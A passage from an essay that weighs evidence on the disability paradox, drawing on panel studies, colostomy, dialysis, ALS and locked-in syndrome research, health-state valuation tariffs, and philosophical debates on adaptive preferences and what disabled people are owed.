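A recent Australian study appears to contradict the disability paradox. For up to ten years, Rubayyat Hashmi and three colleagues followed 3,724 people who reported a disability in 2011. *How quality of life changes over time for Australians with disability* (2024), Griffith University's summary of the results, answers "Not really" to the question of whether the paradox holds up. It reports that about 33 per cent of the group had a high quality of life throughout, 19 per cent improved, 12 per cent declined and 36.5 per cent scored low throughout. People with higher incomes and fewer or less severe disabilities tended to do better.

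The study measured quality of life with the SF-6D, which combines answers about physical functioning, limits on work and other daily roles, social functioning, pain, mental health and vitality into one score, where 1 is full health. As with the EQ-5D, paralysis lowers the score however happy the person is. People with more physical disability therefore get lower scores partly because the questions cover physical functioning. The same is true of psychological disability, the strongest predictor of a low score, because the questions also cover mental health.

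The SF-6D is partly a capacity-based measure, so it cannot show whether people with little capacity are satisfied with their lives. Respondents to the survey that Hashmi and colleagues used also reported directly how satisfied they were, and those answers would have made a better test. Hashmi and colleagues cite a Dutch study that used ratings of well-being, in which the paradox held for life satisfaction and depressed mood but not for positive feelings.

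The Australian study also began with people who were already disabled, so it cannot show what happened when their disabilities started. From one survey round to the next, someone with a single disability had about a 25 per cent chance of reporting none, so some of the people who did well may no longer have been disabled.

Even so, more than a third of the group had persistently poor health-related quality of life. They lived with pain, low mood, exhaustion, restricted activities or some combination of these, and the disability paradox gives no reason to ignore them. But Hashmi and colleagues could not test the paradox itself, because they did not measure how people rated their lives overall or what outsiders expected.

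### Permanent and reversible colostomies

If adding options makes people better off, patients whose disability might be reversed should do better than patients whose disability is permanent. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) tested nearly the opposite prediction, that hope of a reversal would keep people from adapting. They surveyed 71 patients at the University of Michigan who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation on the small bowel. Forty-one had been told that surgeons might later restore normal bowel function, and 30 knew that the change was permanent.

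Patients rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best. Between the first week at home and six months later, the average rating rose from 5.57 to 6.89 among patients with a permanent colostomy and fell from 5.80 to 5.29 among those still waiting for a possible reversal. Life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 4.06 to 4.52 in the permanent group and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 in the other group. The falls were too small to rule out chance, but the difference between the two groups' changes over time was statistically significant on both scales. The groups reported similar trouble with symptoms such as leaking bags.

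Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Accepting a loss is painful, so people may put it off while they think they might not have to. They may not want to make the effort to adjust to something temporary. Hoping for a better future may also keep reminding them of what is wrong with the present.

The sample was small, and only 19 of the 30 patients in the permanent group and 14 of the 41 in the reversible group provided usable ratings at both the beginning and the end. The groups also differed in how many patients had surgery because of cancer, with 18 of 30 in the permanent group but only 7 of 41 in the reversible group. A cancer patient may be happier after six months simply because the treatment seems to have worked. Smith and colleagues adjusted for the cause of the surgery, but such adjustments are unreliable in a sample this small.

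They also left out patients' ratings after a reversal. Thirteen patients had had their colostomies reversed by the six-month survey, so the 14 remaining in the reversible group were still waiting, and some of them may have had complications or disappointments. For the combined group of 27 to match the permanent group, the 13 missing ratings would have had to average about 8.6 out of 10 on the ladder, which is very high, but only about 5.1 out of 7 for life satisfaction, which is quite possible.

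Peeters and colleagues appear to have studied the same colostomy patients, using a different set of questions that also covered how calm, energetic and depressed people felt. They found nothing close to a significant difference between patients with permanent and reversible colostomies. The effect may therefore be limited to how people judge their lives overall, or it may be due to chance.

The study does not refute the gain claim. Smith and colleagues do not recommend permanent colostomies for patients who could have temporary ones, and say that almost nobody would choose a permanent disability over a temporary one. Six months of lower satisfaction may be worth accepting for decades of normal bowel function. But if the finding is right, an option can make someone worse off before they use it. A patient who cannot settle into a new life because a better one might be coming is a plausible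 exception to Kreps's assumption that adding options never makes a menu worse.

A locked-in patient can start using an eye tracker today and find out whether it helps, but the promise of a brain implant in five years might keep the patient waiting. That promise would immediately raise an option score with a long enough horizon. No one has tested whether such promises interfere with adaptation in locked-in syndrome. Smith and colleagues raise a similar worry about spinal cord injuries, saying that doctors sometimes go along with patients' unrealistic hopes of a cure.

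### How far the results apply to locked-in syndrome

Household panels provide almost no direct evidence about people with locked-in syndrome, who would suffer a large loss and recover little of it if the trend with severity continued that far. Oswald and Powdthavee counted someone as severely disabled if they could not work or climb stairs, even if they could talk, cook and dress and so had far more options than someone who can only blink.

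Studies of people with severe paralysis have a different weakness because they usually begin after the injury. For *Life satisfaction 18 months and 10 years following spinal cord injury*, Dixon, Derrett and colleagues (2023) recruited patients through New Zealand's two spinal units and first interviewed them six months after their injuries. This design can show how satisfaction changes later, but not how far it fell at the start. The six-year follow-up of French locked-in patients started even later, so its finding of no overall change provides little evidence about the first years.

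How a disability begins may also matter. In the British panel, a handful of people disabled by accidents dropped nearly two points on a seven-point scale, then regained slightly more than half of that within two years. A stroke is also sudden, but patients may then have stable years in which to adapt, whereas patients with ALS have to keep adapting to new losses.

The panel results can be reconciled with the positive ratings from locked-in patients. The severely disabled people in the British panel rated their lives at 4.05 on average, more than a point below people without disabilities but at about the midpoint of the scale. A locked-in patient could likewise have lost a great deal and still rate life above the midpoint of the ACSA, so the good ratings do not show that the loss was small.

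How strongly the panels support the level claim depends on which analysis is right. The fixed-effects estimate of the loss after three years of severe disability is about a third of a standard deviation, which would make people worse off but hardly "far worse off". The random-effects estimate is about four-fifths of a standard deviation, and some of Lucas's figures are larger. The fixed-effects estimate is probably closer to the effect of disability itself, at least for people who stay in the surveys.

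## How patients' ratings compare with outsiders'

The panel studies measure how far people's ratings fall when they become disabled. The disability paradox also depends on how far other people expect those ratings to fall, so researchers have asked patients and their relatives, clinicians or members of the public the same questions. Strangers tend to be far too pessimistic, while people who live with the patients judge more accurately. However, outsiders are more optimistic than patients about pain.

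### Emergency staff and people with spinal cord injuries

Some of the widest gaps appear in *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994), which surveyed 153 nurses, doctors and technicians at three trauma centres. Eighteen per cent imagined they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92 per cent of 128 people who had survived such an injury high in the spine were glad to be alive. Seventeen per cent of the staff expected their quality of life would be average or better, and 86 per cent of the survivors rated theirs that way. Twenty-two per cent of the staff would want nothing done to keep them alive after such an injury, and another 23 per cent would want only pain relief.

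The survivors' figures leave out people who died, including any who refused treatment because they did not want to live with the injury. Counting the missing people would close the gap, lowering the share glad to be alive to 18 per cent, only if there were more than four of them for each person who answered and none of them were glad.

Gerhart and Corbet (1995), in *Uninformed Consent*, compare the self-esteem of patients and staff. The staff answered once as themselves and once as if they had quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs).

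| Share who agree that they | Staff, as themselves | Survivors | Staff, imagining the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| are people of worth | 98% | 95% | 55% |
| are satisfied with themselves overall | 95% | 72% | 57% |
| sometimes feel useless | 50% | 73% | 91% |
| sometimes think they are no good | 26% | 39% | 83% |

The staff correctly expected survivors to give worse answers than their own on all four statements, but they overestimated the difference. They expected the share satisfied with themselves to be 38 points lower among survivors, and it was 23 points lower. They expected a 43-point gap in the share who felt they were a person of worth, and the gap was 3 points. The staff were most accurate about feelings that the injury does seem to affect, and were badly wrong about whether people with quadriplegia respect themselves.

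### Relatives and doctors of people with ALS

The general public, carers and doctors with little experience of ALS may underestimate patients' quality of life, according to *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS*. In one comparison, 89 patients rated their own quality of life, 86 carers rated that of the patient they looked after, and 102 healthy people of similar age rated an imaginary patient's. The carers and the healthy people gave lower ratings than the patients and expected more depression than the patients reported. The healthy people also expected a stronger wish for an early death. Outsiders who were doing well themselves tended to think the patients were too, so their ratings partly reflected their own state of mind.

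Experience seems to make doctors' estimates more accurate. When 105 German neurologists estimated the quality of life of ALS patients on ventilators or feeding tubes, the 22 with the most experience gave estimates that did not differ significantly from patients' own reports, though they still overestimated depression in patients on ventilators. Twenty-two doctors are too few to show that experience eliminates the error, and doctors who choose to work with these patients may have been more hopeful from the start.

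These beliefs can affect decisions about treatment. In *One third of physicians discuss exit strategies with patients*, a survey of German and Polish neurologists, 70.5 per cent named low quality of life as a likely main reason why ALS patients would want to hasten their deaths. Doctors without training in palliative care were more likely to give this reason. Doctors who give it may be right about the patients who ask to die, but it would be a mistake to assume that other ALS patients also have a low quality of life.

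In *Depression and QOL in patients with ALS* (2011), Grehl, Rupp and colleagues described the published comparisons between patients and close relatives as equivocal, and later results are still mixed. Yoshiki and colleagues cite two studies of locked-in patients in which relatives or carers gave lower ratings than the patients, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Aust and colleagues asked the partners of their 15 locked-in patients to guess how the patients had rated their own lives. The partners' median guess was 5 out of 10, slightly above the patients' median of 4. When both rated the five areas of life that mattered most to the patient, the partners' median was 58 out of 100 and the patients' was 66, but chance could explain the difference.

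Individual partners still made large errors. On the five-area measure, eight guessed too low and six too high. Patients whose partners guessed too low had a median score of 78, compared with 45 for those whose partners guessed too high. This pattern arises whenever guesses stay near the middle of the scale, so it does not show that partners are pessimistic. It does show that partners may think a happy patient is struggling or fail to notice that a patient is unhappy.

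Partners were most clearly wrong about relationships. In the 13 couples where both rated the patient's satisfaction with family, the patients' median rating was 90 and the partners' was 70. Partners who felt more burdened by caring gave lower estimates of the patient's quality of life. Exhaustion may have lowered their estimates, or believing that the patient was miserable may have made caring harder. Patients also overestimated how well their partners were doing. Seven of the 15 partners had clinically relevant anxiety, compared with one patient.

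### Dialysis patients' moods through the day

Patients may overstate their wellbeing on questionnaires, in which case the outsiders' ratings would be more accurate. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* by recording people's moods during daily life. They recruited 49 people with kidney failure who had dialysis for about three hours, three times a week, and 49 healthy people matched to them by age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, usually once in every 90-minute period of the day. At each beep, they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about 40 times.

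The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy people's was 0.83. This difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 0.23. The healthy people then imagined being on dialysis and predicted an average mood of −0.38. They expected to feel about one point worse than in their typical week, eight times the difference Riis and colleagues had measured between the two groups.

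The patients remembered their average mood over the week as 0.70, exactly what the computers had recorded. The healthy people remembered their own week as worse than it had been, at 0.60. People who underestimate their own happiness may well underestimate other people's, but the healthy people's error about their own mood was much smaller than their error about dialysis.

Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part, but unlike most surveys of locked-in patients, this study has information about those who declined. Most of the patients the researchers approached filled in a short questionnaire, and their average mood was 0.74, so the volunteers do not appear to have been unusually cheerful. The results are still little evidence of how far people can adapt to paralysis, because most people on dialysis can talk, travel and hold a job.

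### Putting a number on a state of health

Health-state valuation turns judgements of this kind into numbers. Researchers describe a state of health, usually to members of the public, and work out a value for it on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. In the time trade-off method, people imagine living in the state for ten years and say how many years of full health would be equally good. Someone who answers six values the state at 0.6. In the standard gamble, people say what risk of death they would accept for a cure, and someone who would accept up to 40 per cent also values the state at 0.6. A negative value means people consider the state worse than being dead.

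These values affect who gets treatment. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) explain in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* that British decisions about paying for new drugs draw on the public's answers to such questions. Patients usually value their own condition more highly than outsiders do. In a 1978 study that Riis and colleagues cite, dialysis patients valued life on dialysis at 0.56, while healthy people valued it at 0.39. Boyd (1990) gave the same description of a colostomy to patients who had one, cancer patients treated without one, specialists and two groups of healthy people, so that everyone was judging the same thing. Riis and colleagues count the results as another example of the gap.

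With the EQ-5D questionnaire, researchers don't have to value every condition separately. Its five questions cover mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the older version, each has three possible answers, from no problems to the worst level. A tariff based on the public's trade-offs then converts the five answers into a value.

Suppose a paralysed person gives the worst answer on mobility, self-care and usual activities but has no pain and no anxiety. The older British tariff starts at 1 and makes these deductions:

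| Reason | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Any problem at all | 0.081 |
| Worst level of mobility | 0.314 |
| Worst level of self-care | 0.214 |
| Worst level of usual activities | 0.094 |
| At least one answer at the worst level | 0.269 |
| **Remaining value** | **0.028** |

A year of this person's life counts as 0.028 of a healthy year, or about ten days. A treatment that kept the person alive for ten more years would count for less than one that gave someone else four more months in full health. A cure would be worth nearly as much per year as saving a healthy person's life. The tariff is in effect a numerical version of the level claim. Tariffs for other countries, or for the newer version with five answers per question, give different values.

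The same deductions, plus others for pain and anxiety, exactly reproduce the scores of the four locked-in patients in *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation*. These patients also rated their own health that day and completed a separate mental health scale, so their answers can be compared with the public's values.

| Patient | EQ-5D value | Own rating of health (0–100) | Mental health (0–100) |
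|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.429 | 2 | 60 |
| B | −0.166 | 50 | 76 |
| C | 0.122 | 100 | 92 |
| D | −0.166 | 40 | 76 |

Three of the four patients had better mental health scores than the average of 62.7 in a group of Swedish stroke patients, and patient A was just below it. Yet the tariff rates the health of A, B and D as worse than being dead. The disagreement is most obvious for B and D, who rated their own health near the middle of the scale.

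Patient A's own rating of 2 out of 100 is as bleak as the tariff value. A was the only patient to report the worst level of pain, which lowers the tariff value by 0.386, but A's answers on the other questionnaire indicated little pain. Relatives or assistants helped to convey the patients' answers and answered some questions themselves, which might explain the inconsistency. With four patients, one such error could change the comparison considerably.

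### Why the ratings might differ

One explanation, **misprediction**, is that outsiders wrongly predict how they would feel, either because they focus on what they would lose and overlook what would stay the same, or because they forget that people adapt. If this is right, patients should feel about as good from moment to moment as their overall ratings suggest. Outsiders' predictions should also improve when they are reminded that people adapt or get to know patients.

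Another is **response shift**, which Yoshiki and colleagues divide into three forms:

- In recalibration, the numbers change their meaning. A woman who once kept 8 out of 10 for a holiday by the sea now gives an 8 to a day without breathing problems.
- In reprioritisation, different things count. Her career used to matter most to her, and now it is her family.
- In reconceptualisation, her whole idea of a good life changes. She used to think of it as achievement and now thinks of it as peace of mind.

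Of the three forms of response shift, only recalibration would make a patient's rating misleading about how good she feels. If patients have recalibrated, they should rate other misfortunes more generously as well as their own, and the gap between their ratings and outsiders' should shrink when a scale defines its points clearly. If either of the other two forms has occurred, patients should differ from outsiders in what they consider important. A patient whose family life is going well may really be better off for caring more about it, although some philosophers would want to know why her priorities changed.

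The third explanation is that **the two groups answer different questions**. A healthy person who hears "life with paralysis" may think about becoming paralysed and the shock and grief of it, while a patient thinks about an ordinary day eight years later. If so, neither group need be wrong. The EQ-5D makes such misunderstandings easy. The worst level of mobility on the older version is being confined to bed, and members of the public had this in mind when they valued it. All four Swedish patients were at that level, but they got about in electric wheelchairs.

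*It must be awful for them* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2006) connects this explanation to prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from their current position, and each further step away from it matters less. To a healthy person, mild and severe lung disease may look similar because both are much worse than their own health. A patient whose disease lies between the two should see one as a clear improvement and the other as a clear loss. Lacey and colleagues found that both the rater's perspective and the context of the task affected ratings of health conditions. Raters may also interpret the numbers on the scale differently.

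### Experiments that separate the explanations

The dialysis study supports the misprediction explanation. If patients had been miserable between questionnaires, their ratings on the handheld computers should have shown it. But recalibration could affect momentary ratings too, since a patient's "very pleasant" might be a healthy person's "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because earlier work had found a larger gap rather than a smaller one on scales with well-defined points.

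Loewenstein and Ubel describe a more direct test of recalibration. People with diabetes or emphysema and people without them rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia, before rating one of the two diseases. The patients did not rate the other items higher than healthy people did, as they would have if they had simply become more generous with high numbers. They also ranked their own disease as less bad relative to the other items than healthy people did, and stretching or squeezing a scale cannot change the order of its items.

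Recalibration does happen in some settings. Loewenstein and Ubel report that older people mean something different by "perfect health" than young people do, and so report less of a decline than they would otherwise. Patient C in the Swedish survey may be a more striking example. C needed help around the clock and could walk only a few steps with support, but reported no problems with usual activities and rated recovery from the stroke at 100 out of 100. C must have had a new idea of what counts as usual, or of what it means to recover. Patient D rated recovery at only 10 out of 100 and still had a mental health score of 76, so people can have good mental health scores without redefining their losses.

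There is also evidence that patients change their priorities. Eleven of Aust and colleagues' 15 patients chose their marriage or partnership as one of the most important areas of their lives, and their median satisfaction with it was 100 out of 100. Their partners rarely chose it. We cannot tell how much the patients' priorities had shifted, because we do not know what they would have chosen before they fell ill.

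Patients might also rate their well-being higher when they think the researchers are interested in their illness. To test this, a team phoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call was from their clinic and the other half that it was from a local university. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, average life satisfaction was the same in both groups, although Ubel's earlier description suggested that the introduction changed how patients rated their well-being. Satisfaction with health and satisfaction with life were more closely linked among patients who thought the clinic was calling.

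In another experiment, healthy people recalled good and bad events in their own lives and considered whether their feelings had faded faster than they had expected. Afterwards, they gave higher estimates of the quality of life of people with paraplegia or an amputated leg. Misprediction implies this result, and the other two explanations do not obviously predict it. However, after several minutes of thinking about adaptation, participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. Reminding people of what would stay the same seems less effective at raising their estimates. Riis and colleagues cite two studies that make it less plausible that outsiders misjudge mainly because they dwell on the loss.

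Overall, misprediction best explains strangers' large errors, probably mainly because strangers don't realize how much patients adapt. This explanation is also consistent with the better guesses of experienced neurologists and some patients' partners. Response shift and differences in the questions asked probably add to the gap. None of these experiments included locked-in patients, whose losses are far greater than those of someone with diabetes and who may have had to revise their ideas of a good life more thoroughly.

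### Former patients and people in pain

In *Misremembering colostomies*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 people who had received colostomies, 100 of whom had since regained normal bowel function. On the time trade-off, these former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as the public did. This is evidence against the explanation that outsiders misjudge a condition because they haven't experienced it, since the former patients had.

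Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients did not remember their experience accurately and may have relied instead on a theory about what a colostomy must have done to their lives. The dialysis patients seem to have overestimated how good life is without kidney disease, so people appear to misjudge whichever state they are not in. These patients estimated that their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never had the disease, but healthy people recorded an average of 0.83.

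But the former patients could also be the better judges, because they have lived both with and without the condition and can compare the two. A current patient may have stopped noticing what is missing. *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients*, a chapter in a book on disability, considers valuing health states by asking former patients.

Current and former patients may also both be describing their own experience correctly. People whose colostomies were later reversed had often hoped for this all along, and Smith and colleagues suggested in *Happily Hopeless* that such hope may keep people from adapting. Former patients may therefore remember a time that really was worse for them. Asking the same people during and after their colostomies could show whether their memories had changed.

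Pain reverses the usual pattern. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) report that people in pain value their condition lower than people without pain do. The researchers had expected outsiders to underestimate how bad a condition is when it has no clear outward sign. This matters for locked-in syndrome because about half the patients in the French survey reported pain. A visitor can see that a patient cannot move and may overestimate how bad that is, but may not notice the pain. A capacity-based measure can also miss pain, because pain lowers the score only if it stops the patient from doing something.

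### Giving up years of life for a cure

Contented patients may still strongly want to be rid of their condition. Loewenstein and Ubel report that colostomy patients, whose moods were similar to other people's, would give up a median of 18 months out of ten years to have normal bowel function. That puts the value of life with a colostomy at 102/120, or 0.85. Many dialysis patients in earlier research would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys, so they valued life on dialysis at less than 0.5.

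Part of this willingness could come from mistaken forecasts. Someone who expects a cure to raise their average mood from 0.70 to 1.16 will give up more for it than someone who expects a rise to 0.83. If mistaken forecasts were the whole explanation, correcting them should change people's trade-offs. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an experiment in which healthy people each valued one of four conditions (paraplegia, colostomy, amputation or chronic pain), some after doing the exercise about adaptation. For all four conditions, the exercise made no significant difference to the number of years they would give up or the risk of death they would accept.

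Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about more than how they feel. Illness and disability limit what a person can do, and people may want a wider range of options even if they have adapted emotionally to a narrow one. This is the strongest support for a capacity-based measure in the research on patients, because it comes from people who are already doing well. However, it does not show that every option counts. A dialysis patient who wants working kidneys may want to eat normally and have three free afternoons a week, rather than to have more options in general.

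The experiment is also limited because its participants were only imagining a disability, and healthy people's trade-offs may reflect a dislike of disability that information about happiness would not change. Patients' trade-offs are better evidence, but they vary. Gerhart and Corbet cite interviews in which many people disabled by injury were so satisfied with their lives that the idea of becoming able-bodied again did not appeal to them, or appealed only in part.

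The colostomy figure supports the gain claim and counts against the level claim. Patients would give up a lot to regain the lost function, yet they value their present lives at 85 per cent of a healthy life. The dialysis figure is harder to interpret. A person who would give up half their remaining life for a cure seems to consider themselves far worse off than a healthy person, even though their daily mood is nearly the same. We can't rely on mood alone without treating that answer as an error, or on the trade-off alone without saying that the good moods hardly matter.

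The closest evidence for locked-in patients concerns a choice between life and death. Nine of the 11 patients on invasive ventilation in Aust and colleagues' study would choose it again, as would nearly all of the patients whom Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues interviewed in Poland. By this choice, these patients put a value above zero on lives that the older British tariff could easily rate below zero. Their answers don't show how many of their remaining years they would give up to move and speak again.

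## Whether a person's own assessment should settle the matter

Suppose Julio Lopes is, as he says, happier than he had ever thought possible in his situation, and neither politeness nor response shift has inflated his report. Every major theory of well-being can then count his life as a good one, but they disagree about whether his stroke left him worse off than he would otherwise have been. His own assessment cannot settle that, because he has not lived the life he would have had without it. His assessment also does not settle what other people owe him, which may not depend on how happy he is.

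### What three theories say about a contented life

Hedonists think that well-being consists of pleasant experiences and freedom from unpleasant ones. On their view, Lopes is doing well if his days feel good, and paralysis matters only through its effect on how he feels. Many ordinary pleasures require no movement, and Graham mentions favourite music, an exciting match on television, a gentle massage and a warm breeze. Hedonists should worry much more about pain, and about the misery of following a conversation while everyone talks as if one were not there. If a person who can only blink has days as pleasant as an athlete's, hedonists must count the two as equally well off. So if the good ratings reflect how patients feel, hedonists must reject the level claim.

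Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Before his stroke, Lopes presumably wanted many things he can no longer have. Graham argues that a desire stops counting once a person gives it up. A child may want to eat ice cream every day as an adult, but if they no longer want to when they grow up, they gain nothing from doing it. On this view, locked-in patients who have come to want different things lose less than outsiders suppose.

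But people can be content and still have strong unmet desires. The colostomy patients, for example, were in good spirits but would have given up part of their lives for a cure. A locked-in man may enjoy his days and still badly want to speak in his own voice. Desire theorists would say he is worse off because he can't, whereas hedonists would say so only if this made his days less pleasant.

Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Their lists usually include happiness, achievement, knowledge, close relationships, autonomy and the experience of beauty. Lopes does well on several. Graham cites the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. By that definition, writing a book with small head movements is a considerable achievement. Relationships remain possible too, and Graham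 argues that being cared for can be a valuable relationship even for someone who cannot communicate.

Autonomy is harder to settle by a person's own assessment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Dan Brock argues that serious disabilities can exclude people from valuable activities and limit their control over their own lives, even if they have adapted and feel content. Richard Kraut, whom Graham also discusses, thinks that people flourish by developing and exercising their powers, including physical ones, so paralysis is a loss in itself. Schroeder notes in *Health, Disability, and Well-Being* that some philosophers treat health as part of well-being. On any of these views, a contented patient can lack something important without feeling its absence.

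### Sour grapes

Critics of self-assessment worry that people with few options learn to want little. Preferences that people form by adjusting their wants to what is available are called adaptive preferences. The political theorist Jon Elster explained what can go wrong with them using the standard example of Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) explains that accounts in this tradition locate the fault in how the preference formed. The fox changed his mind without noticing why, and fooled himself about the fruit. On these accounts, if he had deliberately developed a taste for sweeter fruit on a lower branch, his new preference would be sound.

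Contented locked-in patients do not seem to be fooling themselves by belittling what they lost. A patient who did that would deny that life before the paralysis had been any better. But Shepherd (2018), in *Disabilities and wellbeing*, points out that only five of the 65 patients in the 2008 French survey gave their present lives a +5, the rating for their best period before the paralysis. Nearly all of the patients, including most of the happy ones, therefore rated their best years above the present.

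The economist Amartya Sen concluded that satisfaction is a poor guide to what people should receive, because people can come to expect deprivation. His example is from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, when 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers, although the widows were more malnourished. A government that allocated healthcare by these answers would have treated the widowers first.

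The widows' answers conflicted with medical facts that anyone could check. A locked-in patient who rates life at +3 makes no claim about muscles or lungs that a doctor could correct, so the widows' example gives little reason to think the patient is mistaken. The example does apply to equipment and care, because the Polish patients' contentment without eye trackers doesn't show that they don't need them.

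Unlike Elster, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks an adaptive preference is a problem only if it is for something a person should not prefer. Most people give up childhood dreams of becoming a great opera singer or basketball player, often without noticing, and are better for it. SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, made videos to show women more of their options. Nussbaum says nobody would have called the videos progress if they had taught women to hide at home all day. Judging which preferences to trust therefore requires a prior view of what is valuable. Nussbaum's is a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and emotional attachments.

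The wording of such a list matters a great deal to disabled people. An early version of Nussbaum's list included the exercise of the five senses. Since she held that people need every basic capability to flourish, this implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish. From about 2000 she widened the item to being able to use the senses, imagine, think and reason, which a blind person can do. That is a reasonable correction, but it also suggests that disabled people's lives are evidence about what belongs on the list, as well as something the list is used to assess.

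### Why disabled people's reports deserve weight

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009) argued against this use of the list in *Disability and adaptive preference*. If physical disability means lacking a central capability, a disabled person who prefers their life as it is must prefer something inferior, and by Nussbaum's test, we should disregard the preference. Barnes replies that whether disability makes a life worse is the question in dispute. Anyone who dismisses the testimony because disability is bad has assumed the answer and needs independent evidence for it.

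*What are Adaptive Preferences?* describes a related danger of circularity. Nussbaum wants the list of capabilities to come from agreement among people with reliable preferences, but a preference counts as reliable only if it favours what is on the list. The contentment of people who lack a listed capability could then never count as evidence against including it.

In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes (2016) argues from history for trusting disabled people's testimony. Majorities that dismissed what a marginalised group said about its own well-being have often been wrong, and their mistakes have done serious harm. She cites the treatment of gay people in the 1950s and transgender people in the 1980s. She accepts that disabled people can be wrong about their own well-being, but thinks others need very good reasons to conclude that they are systematically mistaken. The emergency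 staff who imagined having a spinal cord injury made poor predictions, which supports her view.

The argument is somewhat weaker for locked-in syndrome. It gives us reason to believe the patients who testify, and Tony Nicklinson's testimony deserves the same respect as Lopes's, but we can't infer from it what the patients who never answered would have said. A critic can also accept every contented report and point to what patients would give up for a cure. That is the sort of independent evidence Barnes asks for, because it comes from people with the condition and does not assume that disability is bad.

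Drawing on the philosopher Donald Bruckner, Graham proposes that we should trust an adaptive preference unless the person would reject it on reflection. For example, a golfer who is not good enough to turn professional may become an instructor and, on reflection, be glad of the change. It would be odd to insist that he is doing badly. Researchers could ask locked-in patients how they came to value what they now value, and whether they are glad of the change. A long written interview might show this, though a rating from −5 to +5 cannot.

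### Good lives that could have been better

Barnes defends what she calls the mere-difference view, on which disability does not by itself make people worse off. She told the philosopher Peter Singer, in *New Podcast Release*, that she regrets the word "mere", because a substantial disability is one of the most significant facts about a person's life. She compares disability to having children, which can enrich a life or ruin it depending on the circumstances. Deafness was terrible for Beethoven, but a deaf friend of hers enjoys being able to retreat from a noisy city into silence. Barnes is talking mainly about physical disabilities, and she accepts that some people's disabilities simply harm them.

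Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo, in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being* (2017), examine four interpretations of the claim that disability is typically bad for people and reject all of them. They think most disabilities are neutral in one sense, and that no simple generalisation holds in other important senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which they wrote with David Wasserman, separates three things that people might mean when they call a disability bad:

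- It is intrinsically bad if it directly lowers well-being, whatever else is true. Chronic pain is a plausible example. Being unable to move an arm is much less plausible, because any harm seems to come from what the person then cannot do.
- It is instrumentally bad if, on balance, it brings about bad things or prevents good ones. Paralysis kept Jean-Dominique Bauby from touching his son.
- It is comparatively bad if it leaves a person worse off than they would have been without it.

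A good self-assessment is compatible with all three. Suppose a woman's uncle left her a house, but her cousin hid the will. She may be very happy and never learn of the house, but she could still be worse off than if she had received it. Similarly, a locked-in patient can have a good life that is still worse than the life they would have had without the syndrome.

Campbell and Stramondo are generalising about disability as a whole, so they can allow that locked-in syndrome is an exception. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that if each disability were neutral, a person who had every disability at once would be no worse off than anyone else, which is impossible to believe. The encyclopedia's reply is that people have more routes to friendship and other goods than they need. Losing one ability may close few of these routes, but losing enough abilities may leave almost no route to some goods,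 and locked-in syndrome comes closer to that point than most conditions.

Shepherd accepts that deafness, blindness and some mobility impairments are mere differences, but he treats locked-in syndrome as an exception. He argues that it tends to make people worse off because it reduces their control over their situation. He means the capacities that let people seek out good experiences, avoid bad ones, direct their own thoughts and act in the world. These may include what a person can do with the help of carers and equipment. The link between recovered speech and happiness in the French survey fits his account.

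His evidence is weaker than he suggests. He reads most ratings below +5 as a sign of lost well-being, but few people would rate an ordinary year as highly as the best period of their lives. He also counts low anxiety, rare suicidal thoughts and a feeling of being able to deal with events as signs of control, though these are close to measures of well-being themselves. And he cites Rousseau and colleagues as showing that electronic communication devices helped, though their survey found no such benefit.

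Shepherd's account is still a more promising capacity-based measure than a count of options. He gives control over one's inner life more weight than control over one's body, and thinks a person needs surprisingly little bodily control to do well. An alert patient who can plan, remember and imagine would therefore score far higher on his account than on a measure of empowerment, where the patient has only a few bits. Shepherd also concedes that in an ideal society locked-in syndrome might be a mere difference.

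### What a society owes

Defenders of capacity-based measures have a better reply to the surveys than disputing the ratings. They can say that the measures were meant to show what people are entitled to, not how happy they are, and that a contented person can still be entitled to a great deal.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* refines this reply by distinguishing two ways a preference can mislead. A well-being adaptive preference is a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, while a justice adaptive preference is a poor guide to what that person is owed. A widow who gives most of her food to her children may be acting rationally, either because she cares more about them than about herself or because she will depend on them later. Her preference is then a good guide to her interests but not to what she is owed, since she is still entitled to enough food. *Disability, rationality,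 and justice* adds that only the well-being kind is irrational, so we can set a preference aside when deciding what people are owed without insulting those who hold it.

On this reading, the surveys do not refute a low score, because the score no longer predicts how a person rates her own life. A locked-in woman who rates her life at +4 may be right and still have a strong claim to an eye tracker, a suitable wheelchair and enough carers. But anyone who defends the measure this way has to give up the level claim, and so cannot cite the score as evidence that she has a bad life.

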